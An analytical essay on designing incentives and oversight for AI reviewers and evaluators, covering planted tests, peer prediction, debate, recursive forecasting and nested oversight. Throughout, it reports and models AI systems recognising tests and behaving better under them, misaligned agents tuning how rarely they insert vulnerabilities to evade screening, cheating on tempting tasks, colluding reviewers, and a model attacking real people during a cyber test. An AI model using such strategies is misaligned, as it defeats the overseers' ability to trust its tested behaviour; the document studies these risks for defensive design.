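Each day the employer tells Friday to work, with probability μ, or to shirk, with probability 1 − μ, and keeps the instruction secret from Robinson. Robinson earns 1/μ for reporting "worked" when Friday was told to work, 1/(1 − μ) for reporting "shirked" when Friday was told to shirk, and nothing if his report doesn't match the instruction. The instructions have to vary because if Friday were told to work every day, Robinson could report "worked" without looking, and Friday, with nobody watching, would shirk.

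With μ = 0.9, a correct "worked" pays 1.11 and a correct "shirked" pays 10. Robinson has three sensible plans.

| Robinson's plan | Expected pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and report the truth | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rest and report "worked" | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest and report "shirked" | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three are worth 2, so Robinson is willing to monitor but has no reason to prefer it. The employer can make monitoring strictly better just by scaling up the payments. If both double, monitoring is worth 4 and resting is worth 3, whichever word Robinson reports.

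Doubling the payments also leaves a margin for error in Robinson's beliefs. With payments of 2.22 and 20, he monitors if he thinks the chance that Friday has orders to shirk is between 5 and 55 per cent. With the original payments, he had to believe it was exactly 10 per cent.

Friday's pay is simpler. The employer asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ each day, and Friday earns 1/σ if he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he worked. If Robinson monitors one day in five, Friday earns 5 on a confirmed day, for an average of 1 per day worked, which just covers his cost of working. Here too, a slightly larger payment makes the incentive strict.

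### Why nobody has to monitor the monitor

Strulovici's last laboratory could make up its result because nobody after it could make an informed report. Nobody comes after Robinson either, but his employer set the correct answer in advance, so the employer can grade his report without repeating his check.

Robinson might still misbehave in some way that the secret instructions can't expose. Rahman's Theorem 4 covers this case, for organisations with any number of workers and monitors. Suppose Robinson finds an alternative to monitoring as instructed. If this would change the pattern of his reports under some instruction to Friday, the employer can deter it with a contract like the one above. If it would not change the pattern under any instruction, his reports still separate work from shirking just as well, so the alternative is itself a way of monitoring. Robinson might then find another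 undetectable alternative to that one, and so on. But if he has only finitely many options, the search ends at some way of monitoring that he has no reason to abandon.

So the operator must be able to detect shirking by the workers, but not necessarily by the monitor. The operator should not mind if a code reviewer departs from its instructions by reading half as many files, as long as it still catches exactly the same bugs.

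### What the contract requires

One drawback is that the tests waste working days. At μ = 0.9, Friday spends one day in ten idle on orders. The employer can make these days rarer, but the payment for a correct report of "shirked" then rises to 100 at μ = 0.99 and to 1,000 at μ = 0.999. An employer with a limited budget must therefore accept some ordered shirking. Rahman notes that the loss disappears if the secret instruction can be something harmless, such as changing the colour of Friday's socks. Software suits this approach because an operator can plant a bug and remove it before anyone uses the code.

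The employer also has to keep its word. When Robinson correctly reports a day of ordered shirking, the employer owes him 10 and would save money by claiming that Friday had orders to work. Rahman assumes in his main model that the instructions are verifiable and that the contract binds the employer. An automatic scoring rule in training would satisfy these assumptions. An operator would violate them if it rewarded reviewers for catching planted bugs but quietly replaced reviewers that held up too many changes.

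Finally, Friday must keep his instructions secret from Robinson, because otherwise both could rest and Robinson could still give the right answer. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. He describes payments that leave Friday with no wish to reveal his instructions for free, but with only one worker they can't stop Robinson from buying the information. With a second worker, a contract can withstand such deals. In a chain of AI evaluators, the risk would be that a writer model told to insert a bug leaves the reviewer a hint in a comment. The operator can prevent that particular leak by planting the bug after the writer has finished.

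### Planted tests for the three reviewers

In the restaurant example, Ann causes every mismatch. The work a reviewer receives, however, may be flawed whatever the reviewer does, and the operator knows the right answer only for the cases it planted. Suppose that one job in 20 is a planted test and that half of the planted jobs contain a flaw. Reviewer 3 earns R for a correct verdict on a planted job and nothing extra on any other. Checking costs 1, as before, and earns R/20 per job on average. Saying "sound" without checking is right on half of the planted jobs, so it earns R/40. Checking is therefore worthwhile if R is more than 40. Because reviewer 3 can't tell which jobs are planted, it has to check all of them. A reward above 80 would be enough even if the reviewer thought tests were half as common as they are.

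The operator can offer reviewers 1 and 2 the same terms. Under the original rule, a 30 per cent doubt about what reviewer 2 had heard was enough to stop reviewer 1 from checking. With planted tests, a reviewer does not have to predict what the next one will do or believe. It only needs a rough idea of how often the operator plants a test and whether the reward will follow.

Planting flaws may help even without a reward. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* looked up more figures when the experimenters told it the error rate was higher. Planting flaws is one way to raise the actual error rate, so that a reviewer can truthfully be told a higher one.

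But the operator can plant only the kinds of flaws it knows how to make. A reviewer could learn to find those and miss, or choose to ignore, the subtler flaws the operator most wants to find. When the operator can't judge the work at all, it needs a method that doesn't rely on known answers.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction pays evaluators according to how well their reports help to predict the reports of others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models. Several participant models answer the same question independently. A separate model, which they call an expert, states how likely it thinks a second participant's answer is, first without seeing the first participant's answer and then after seeing it. The first participant's score is

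log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

The score is positive if the first answer helped the expert predict the second, and negative if it misled the expert. The expert's own reward comes from a logarithmic scoring rule, so it does best by stating its real probabilities. Every participant takes each role in turn with every other participant.

In code review, suppose that two reviewers read the same change. The change is flawed half the time, and a reviewer that checks is right nine times in ten. Before seeing any report, the expert gives a probability of 0.5 that reviewer B will report "flawed". If reviewer A reports "flawed", the expert raises this to 0.82, the chance that two reviewers who both check will agree. Reviewer A then scores log(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 if B also reports "flawed", and log(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 if B reports "sound". An honest check scores 0.82 × 0.49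 − 0.18 × 1.02 = 0.22 on average. Reporting "sound" without checking matches B only half the time and scores −0.26 on average. If the operator pays 10 for each point, an honest check earns 2.2 on average, which more than covers a cost of 1.

This calculation assumes that reviewer B checks. If both reviewers always say "sound", and the expert knows it, neither report helps to predict the other and both reviewers score 0. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but both would earn more by checking honestly. Under the agreement pay in the three-reviewer chain, by contrast, two reviewers who always say "sound" collect the full reward without checking.

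Theorem 1 in Qiu and colleagues' paper, a classical result they carry over to language models, states the general version. Honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the participants a higher expected score. Another may give them the same score. For example, if everyone swapped the words "sound" and "flawed", and the expert knew it, the reports would predict one another just as well. The theorem assumes each participant already has its answer, so the operator must still compensate participants for the effort of finding it, which caused the trouble in the three-reviewer chain.

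### When the evaluators' beliefs differ

Theorem 1 also assumes that all the participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on the probability of every combination of honest answers. The operator doesn't need to know this prior. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared prior is a strong assumption for models from different companies with different training data.

Under their Theorem 2, the priors may differ, within limits, as long as they are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then close to optimal if there are enough participants and experts. A lie might exploit one expert's odd beliefs, but it gains little when many other experts score it too.

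The number of participants needed can be large. Suppose that two models' probabilities for the same answer never differ by more than a factor of about 2.7, and that one answer never changes the log-probability of another by more than 1. For a question with two possible answers, the formula then gives about 1,300 participants and the same number of experts. This guarantees, with 95 per cent probability, that no participant can raise its average score by more than 0.1 by lying. In the code review example, a gain of 0.1 would be nearly half of what an honest check earns. Pools of this size are sufficient but not necessary, and smaller ones may do well in practice. But the formula offers no real guarantee for a chain with a handful of reviewers.

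### How peer prediction did in experiments

The experiments used much smaller pools. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer whichever had the higher peer-prediction score. A single expert with only 0.135 billion parameters produced the scores, without using the correct answers. The model regained most of the lost accuracy and did better than when it was trained on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

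Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones, using 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. Their explanation is that a strong expert can often work out the answer by itself, so another model's answer hardly affects its prediction. A weak expert relies on the other model's answer, so an honest answer improves its prediction a lot and a misleading one makes it much worse.

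The results varied unevenly with the expert's size. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest version higher on 80 per cent of questions. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on 44 per cent, worse than chance, and one with 7 billion on 74 per cent. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Code review probably has more in common with mathematics, but an operator would want to check the method on cases with known answers before relying on it.

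In most of these tests, the deceptive models were following a prompt that told them to deceive. They weren't choosing answers to maximise a score. The tests therefore show that the score can often detect deception, but the evidence that it works as an incentive comes mainly from the training experiment.

Deception by several participants at once is a more serious problem. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, although results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover only a participant that lies alone. Reviewers copied from one model might well make the same mistake, and peer prediction would then reward it.

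### Reviewers that cannot tell a test from real work

Planted tests avoid that problem because the operator knows the answers, but they depend on the reviewer not recognising them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what an operator can achieve if it can hide which tasks are tests. In the paper's model, the operator doesn't know whether an AI agent is aligned with it or misaligned. The operator gives the agent N tests and, if satisfied, deploys it to perform the same task for real. All the tasks look alike, and the agent remembers nothing from one to the next, which game theorists call imperfect recall. Since the agent can't treat the real task differently, it has to use the same probability p of behaving well every time.

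A misaligned agent gains R if it behaves badly on the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the operator never deploys it. If the operator deploys only agents that behave well in every test, the misaligned agent's expected payoff is

p^N × (R(1 − p) − p),

and this is highest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

Suppose R is 9 and there are nine tests. The agent's best choice is then p = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It passes all nine tests with probability 0.81^9, or about 15 per cent, so the operator catches it about 85 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. If the agent gets through, it still behaves well on the real task 81 per cent of the time, which they call the disciplining effect. With 99 tests, p rises to 0.89, but the chance of passing every test falls to about 1 in 90,000.

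It would be odd to assume that a human employee forgets earlier reviews, but a language model can be made to forget by starting each review in a fresh context. If the agent remembers, the operator can still create some doubt about whether a task is real by choosing the number of tests at random, but only if it can commit to its plan in advance. Without commitment, the agent knows that the next task is real after the largest number of tests the operator might run, and a misaligned agent then behaves badly. By backward induction, passing the tests can never make an agent look better than it did at the start, so in equilibrium the operator does no better than it would by acting on its initial opinion. If the agent forgets, the tests can screen out misaligned types even when the operator can't commit.

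### Agents that plan around the tests

All three of these economists also co-wrote *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), which makes a broader argument about testing. The paper compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an official test and switched to a cleaner mode. It argues that good test results are weak evidence about later behaviour if the system can recognise the test and adapt to it, and that evaluators should work out what such a system would do. This applies even if the system has no real intentions, as was true of the software in the cars.

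Their example is a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. The developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is misaligned, and will deploy it only if it never inserts a vulnerability during testing. On the naive assumption that a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability in 1 per cent of tasks regardless of circumstances, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

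Now suppose instead that the assistant chooses its own rate. It can't tell tests from real uses, gains 1 for every real vulnerability, and neither gains nor loses by writing secure code. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, so a clean record lowers the probability that it is misaligned only from 50 to 27 per cent. If the developer deploys it, it inserts about 10 vulnerabilities in the 10,000 real uses, compared with 100 at the fixed rate. More tests would not catch it more often, because it would lower its rate to match and still get through about 37 per cent of the time. But with 10,000 tests, it would insert only about one vulnerability. (In the model with R = 9, good behaviour on the real task has a cost for the misaligned agent, which limits how far it will go to pass. That is why more tests do screen it out there.)

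Whether planted tests work depends on the clues an agent has for telling them from real tasks. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works, with enough tests, if the clues are only suggestive, meaning that every observation the agent might make on a real task also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. Screening can fail if some real tasks carry a mark that no test has. Kovařík and colleagues describe an agent that behaves well whenever it is unsure and misbehaves only when it sees such a mark. For example, if one real job in ten contained live customer data and no planted job did, a reviewer could neglect those jobs and work honestly on the rest, and no number of planted tests would expose it.

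The opposite kind of clue, a mark that appears only in tests, is less damaging if some tests lack it. The agent behaves well when it sees the mark, but it can't be sure that an unmarked task is real, and an unmarked test can still catch it misbehaving. An operator that worries only about making its tests realistic may therefore overlook clues that appear only in real tasks.

### What current models notice

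In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues described AI models' scores on tests of situational awareness as not particularly impressive, but models have advanced since then. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The same report says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report accompanying AISI's publication, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor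 are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A figure of 96 per cent doesn't settle whether planted tests can work. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is. More importantly, every one of those cases was a test, so the figure doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from ordinary work. A model that raised the same possibility in 96 per cent of its ordinary work would score just as high.

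If the reviewer with one planted job in 20 suspects a test in 96 per cent of both planted and real jobs, its suspicions carry no information, and a reward of just over 40 still makes it check everything. If it instead suspects a test in 96 per cent of planted jobs but only 10 per cent of real ones, a job that arouses no suspicion has only about a 1 in 430 chance of being planted. The reward would have to exceed 857 to make such a job worth checking. With a reward of 100, the reviewer would check only the suspicious jobs and call the rest "sound". The operator would see correct verdicts on 98 per cent of its planted tests, even though the reviewer had skipped 90 per cent of the real jobs.

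So an operator needs to know the difference between the two rates, and the 96 per cent figure is only one of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, may be more common than the company believes.

### Whether noticing changes what they do

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it is the property worth measuring. The post draws on Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to look for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. They found strong evidence of this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up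 from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of how much behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

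The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Operators should still worry about it, because if a reviewer behaves better when it knows it is being tested, planted tests that it recognises will make it look more careful than it is. But the 34 per cent also shows that a model may often suspect tests and still fall for one, at least when nobody points out the test.

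A model's suspicion can also be wrong, which can make its behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

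A reviewer that suspects a job is a test has a reason to check the code if it expects someone to mark its verdict, but it may not bother if it concludes that the code isn't real and nobody will ever run it. Rahman's contract relies on the first response. An operator can encourage that response by rewarding correct verdicts on planted jobs, but it can't tell from the rate of suspicion alone which response it will get.

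Planted flaws may at least be harder to spot than the tests behind these figures, which generally put a model in a situation built to reveal misconduct. To test a code reviewer, an operator can take a real code change and reintroduce a bug that its engineers once fixed, so that very little about the case is artificial. It can also run some tests on copies of its most sensitive real jobs, including their live customer data, so that the reviewer cannot be certain that any class of work is free of tests.

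## The view that a chain holds if one point in it is fixed

Planted tests give every reviewer some work with a known answer, but fixing one reviewer's incentives may be enough. Suppose reviewer 3 in the three-reviewer chain, instead of getting flat pay, earns 4 if its verdict matches what happens once the code is running. Checking now earns it 4 − 1 = 3, while saying "sound" without checking earns 2, so it checks. Reviewer 2 earns 4 for matching reviewer 3, so it faces the same choice between 3 and 2, as does reviewer 1. The operator has changed only the last reviewer's pay, but all three now check, through the same backward induction that made the chain fail without this anchor.

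### Forecasts of later forecasts

A software fault may take months to appear, and an evaluator that responds only to quick rewards will ignore a reward that comes so late. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes a fictional forecasting model, Requiem, with this problem. Requiem predicts events up to a month ahead better than the best human forecasters. Its three-month forecasts read even better but turn out badly. During training, its developers always rewarded it soon after it answered, so they could check its short-range forecasts against events but had to reward the long-range ones according to how good they looked to a grader. If Requiem aims only at whatever earns reward soon, it will write its long-range forecasts to impress the grader.

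Arun's remedy is to replace one long-range forecast with a series of short-range ones. The series for a presidential election on 7 November runs as follows.

| Date | What the model forecasts | What the developers can now score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September | Nothing yet |
| 7 September | What it will say on 7 October | The August forecast |
| 7 October | Who will win the election | The September forecast |
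| 7 November | Nothing, since the result is known | The October forecast |

Every forecast now earns its reward within a month. In October, the model does best by stating its real probability, because its score will depend on the result. In September, it can predict that the October forecast will be honest. Suppose it expects new polls to move that forecast to either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. Under a squared-error score, its best answer is the average, 60 per cent, which is also its own probability that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model could foresee a mistake in a later forecast, its later self would have a reason to avoid it, provided it could spot the mistake too.

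The procedure resembles temporal difference learning, a standard training method that moves each estimate towards the next one. With no intermediate rewards and no discounting, its rule is

V(now) ← V(now) + α[V(next) − V(now)],

where V is the estimate and α sets the size of the correction. Temporal difference learning is a way to teach a skill. Arun wants to draw out a skill the model already has, partly by explaining the scoring to it, and hopes that this will work fairly well even before any training. That is a conjecture, with no experiment behind it so far.

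### How an expected bias grows

The backward argument assumes that only the reward influences the forecasts. Suppose the model also leans towards optimistic answers and, at each date, expects its later forecasts to lean the same way. Arun represents this by having the model choose its forecast p to maximise its expected reward plus a bonus proportional to p, here written b × p. The effect of this bonus depends on the scoring rule.

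The Brier score penalises the squared difference between the forecast p and the next forecast, q. A stage that maximises −(p − q)² + bp reports p = q + b/2, so each stage adds b/2 and the bias grows linearly with the number of stages. With b = 0.04, each stage adds two percentage points. If an honest forecast would be 50 per cent, the first of the three monthly forecasts, in August, is 56 per cent. If the developers asked every week instead, there would be 13 forecasts, and the first would be 76 per cent.

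Under the logarithmic score, the expected reward is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). With the same kind of bonus added, the forecast that maximises the reward satisfies p = q + bp(1 − p). For small probabilities, p is close to q/(1 − b), so each stage multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − b) and the bias grows exponentially. With b = 0.2, an honest forecast of 1 per cent becomes 1.9 per cent after three stages and 15 per cent after 13.

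Some errors enter the chain only once. If the model knows too little about elections, its October forecast will be poor, and its earlier forecasts will predict that poor forecast. Arun also expects training to correct a repeated bias quickly, because each stage produces a visible error. But in the weekly chain, the first forecast is 26 points too high but only two points higher than the forecast used to score it. The squared penalty is 0.0004, compared with 0.068 if the developers could score it against an honest forecast. Ordinary news could easily move a forecast by two points in a week, so the developers might need a large number of questions to notice the bias.

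### Whether the model expects the promised reward

Recursive forecasting needs an outcome that the model can't control. Without one, the forecasts could be anything, as long as they agreed with each other. Arun gives the example of asking whether AI systems will seize power from their developers. The model might reason that systems that seized power would hand out the final reward, and then forecast whatever it expected them to reward. A forecast can also cause its own outcome. If several AI companies asked whether their rivals would keep deploying models cautiously, a forecast that they wouldn't might persuade every company to speed up, which would make the forecast accurate.

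Above all, the model has to believe that the developers will give the rewards they announce. If it thinks that it is in a test and that nobody will score its forecast against the next one, it has no reason to be accurate and may go back to trying to impress a grader. This is a serious condition because current models often suspect that they are being tested. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models, and adds that the method might work almost as well if the model expected the reward only some of the time.

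That seems right if the alternative is no reward at all, because an honest forecast is then still the best one, but it is too hopeful if the alternative is a grader with preferences. Suppose an honest forecast would be 60 per cent, the grader would prefer a bold 90, and at every stage the model assigns a 10 per cent chance to the grader setting its score. If both scores depend on squared error, the October forecast is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 63 per cent. The September forecast is the same weighted average of 63 and 90, or 65.7, and August's is 68.1. In the weekly chain, the first forecast would reach 82 per cent. The effect of a small doubt about the anchor therefore grows along the chain, much as a bias does.

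### A trusted model that oversees a stronger one

For many questions about AI systems, no outcome arrives in time to check the answer. An operator may then start from a model it already trusts, usually a weak one. In nested scalable oversight, this model oversees a somewhat stronger model, which oversees an even stronger one. The fixed point is then at the start of the chain, and trust has to pass from each model to the next.

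Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. The chance that the Guard wins comes from the Elo formula used to rate chess players,

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings in that game. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

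A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They then had models play four games and calculated how often nested oversight would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

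| Game | The Guard's task | Which role improved more with general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
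| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company, as a third model narrates | Guard | 9.4% |

These rates already assume the best number of steps. Dividing the gap into more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so the operator must multiply the probabilities. If both roles improve with general ability at the same rate, n steps succeed with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n,

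where D is the total gap in general ability and A is the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini. For a gap of 400, the formula gives the following.

| Steps | No Guard advantage | Guard advantage of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra steps help only when the game favours the Guard, and then the best number of steps rises with the gap. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best for larger gaps.

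A success rate of about 10 per cent is discouraging, and the rate in Debate is little better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates generally fall as the gap widens. But the games are crude. Engels and colleagues prompted the Houdinis to deceive. They also played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that failure at one step does not make failure at another more likely.

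The calculation also assumes that the anchor, the first Guard, is trustworthy. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it isn't and would approve the next model regardless, the chain can't succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, however many steps it has. At every later step, a Guard that wins has caught a Houdini, but nested oversight then needs that Houdini, or a corrected version of it, to serve as the next Guard. The games measure how often Guards catch misbehaviour, but they don't test whether anyone can turn the offender into an honest overseer. They also don't test whether a Guard would choose to look for misbehaviour, because the prompts told it to win.

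### Debates that a judge settles

Debate could work better with a weak judge than that near-even success rate suggests, because the debaters do most of the checking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, a debater does well by exposing its opponent's mistakes, whereas reviewers rewarded for agreement may do well by sharing a mistake.

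"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may know little about either place but can verify Bob's last statement. The rest follows by working backwards from that statement. Alice's objection fails, so Bali beats Alaska, and Alice should have opened with Bali or somewhere better. The hope is that, in general, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

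Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE through a debate of reasonable length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who just checks proposed answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

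Perfect play may require unlimited computing power. In practice, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, despite knowing there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with these obfuscated arguments. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on that subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge.

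Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If he suspects there is one, he can assign low probabilities, and her argument fails unless she can show that a particular probability is unreasonable. In code review, Alice would have to support her change with tests, and Bob would only have to estimate how much they prove.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. Their proof constructs the estimator's strategy by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so it requires the prover to commit to a strategy first. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.

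To see why stability matters, suppose that Alice has 100 true subclaims and her conclusion needs all of them. If Bob gives each one a probability of 99 per cent, Alice can hardly show that he is wrong. But if the subclaims are independent, his numbers give her conclusion a probability of only 37 per cent. If the conclusion needed just 90 of the 100, the same numbers would make it almost certain. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Stability therefore affects how useful the protocol is, while the protection against false claims holds without it. (The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim.)

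Both kinds of debate rely on the judge being right about the final, narrow claim. A small error rate may be more dangerous than it sounds, because the debaters choose which claim the judge sees. If a judge gets a random 1 per cent of narrow claims wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer towards any of 100 claims, there is a 63 per cent chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. The debater still has to know which one, but could easily learn this if the judge had a consistent bias.

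### Judges who already know the AI's answer

People who judge AI systems do seem to have such a bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people evaluate a model that they know to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they guessed, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the model's 75 per cent.

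The second study gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others and 73 per cent for ten people who worked without AI help. So neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

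The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Offering a later group a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

The first study allows a rough estimate of how such judges would affect the incentives of the stage below them. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant. People ended up favouring the right answer in 72 of these, or 38 per cent, and in 20 of the 72 the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Given the overall accuracy of 71 per cent, people must have accepted about 82 per cent of the model's right answers and about 62 per cent of its wrong ones.

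Suppose an operator pays a reviewer whenever judges like these accept its verdict. A reviewer that doesn't check is right half the time, and the judges accept its verdict about 72 per cent of the time. Checking raises the acceptance rate to 82 per cent, so if a check costs 1, it is worthwhile only when the reward is above about 10. If the judge were always right, a reward above 2 would be enough. An operator can therefore still use a poor judge as an anchor, but must pay a larger reward, and the judge must accept right verdicts more often than wrong ones.

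Hiding the AI's verdict from the judge could help, although the judge may well guess it. Showing the judge arguments for both answers may help too. In the first study, half the participants read such arguments before the discussion. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that the Debate game in Engels and colleagues' paper shows that more capable judges evaluate arguments better. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so these judges may simply have known more of the answers.

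### Passing trust to successors

If people judge this poorly, an AI system might eventually do better in their place. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how developers could let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning more capable AI systems, and make the strategic decisions as well. The AI systems taking over would be only slightly more capable than this work requires. Human oversight may offer little protection by then anyway, because a person who has to approve thousands of pieces of research a day can't read them and ends up approving them unchecked.

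The first system would not have to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which a system is aligned and wise enough to make its successor more so. Suppose the first system has 10 flaws, and each generation removes half the flaws it inherits and introduces two new ones. The number falls to 7, then 5.5, and eventually settles at 4. But if each generation instead increased the inherited flaws by 10 per cent and still introduced two new ones, the number would rise to 13, then 16.3, and keep growing. Extra steps inside the basin repair earlier mistakes, unlike those in nested oversight, which each add another chance to fail.

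Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, it tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at above 90 per cent, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. But a good start is a large assumption, and Redwood mostly sets aside the possibility that the first systems are schemers, which secretly pursue their own goals, or that they behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

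The main objection is that nobody can safely delegate the evaluation of alignment without already having solved much of the alignment problem. Evaluating a successor involves two jobs. The first is to test whether its behaviour violates a given standard, which AI systems already do, since people can check the results against the standard. The second is to decide what the standard should be, and whether an odd result reveals a fault in the successor or in the standard, and here people have no known correct answers to check against. A system could do very well on every task its developers can check and still do the second job badly, and training may make the system worse at it if people reward the conclusions they find reassuring.

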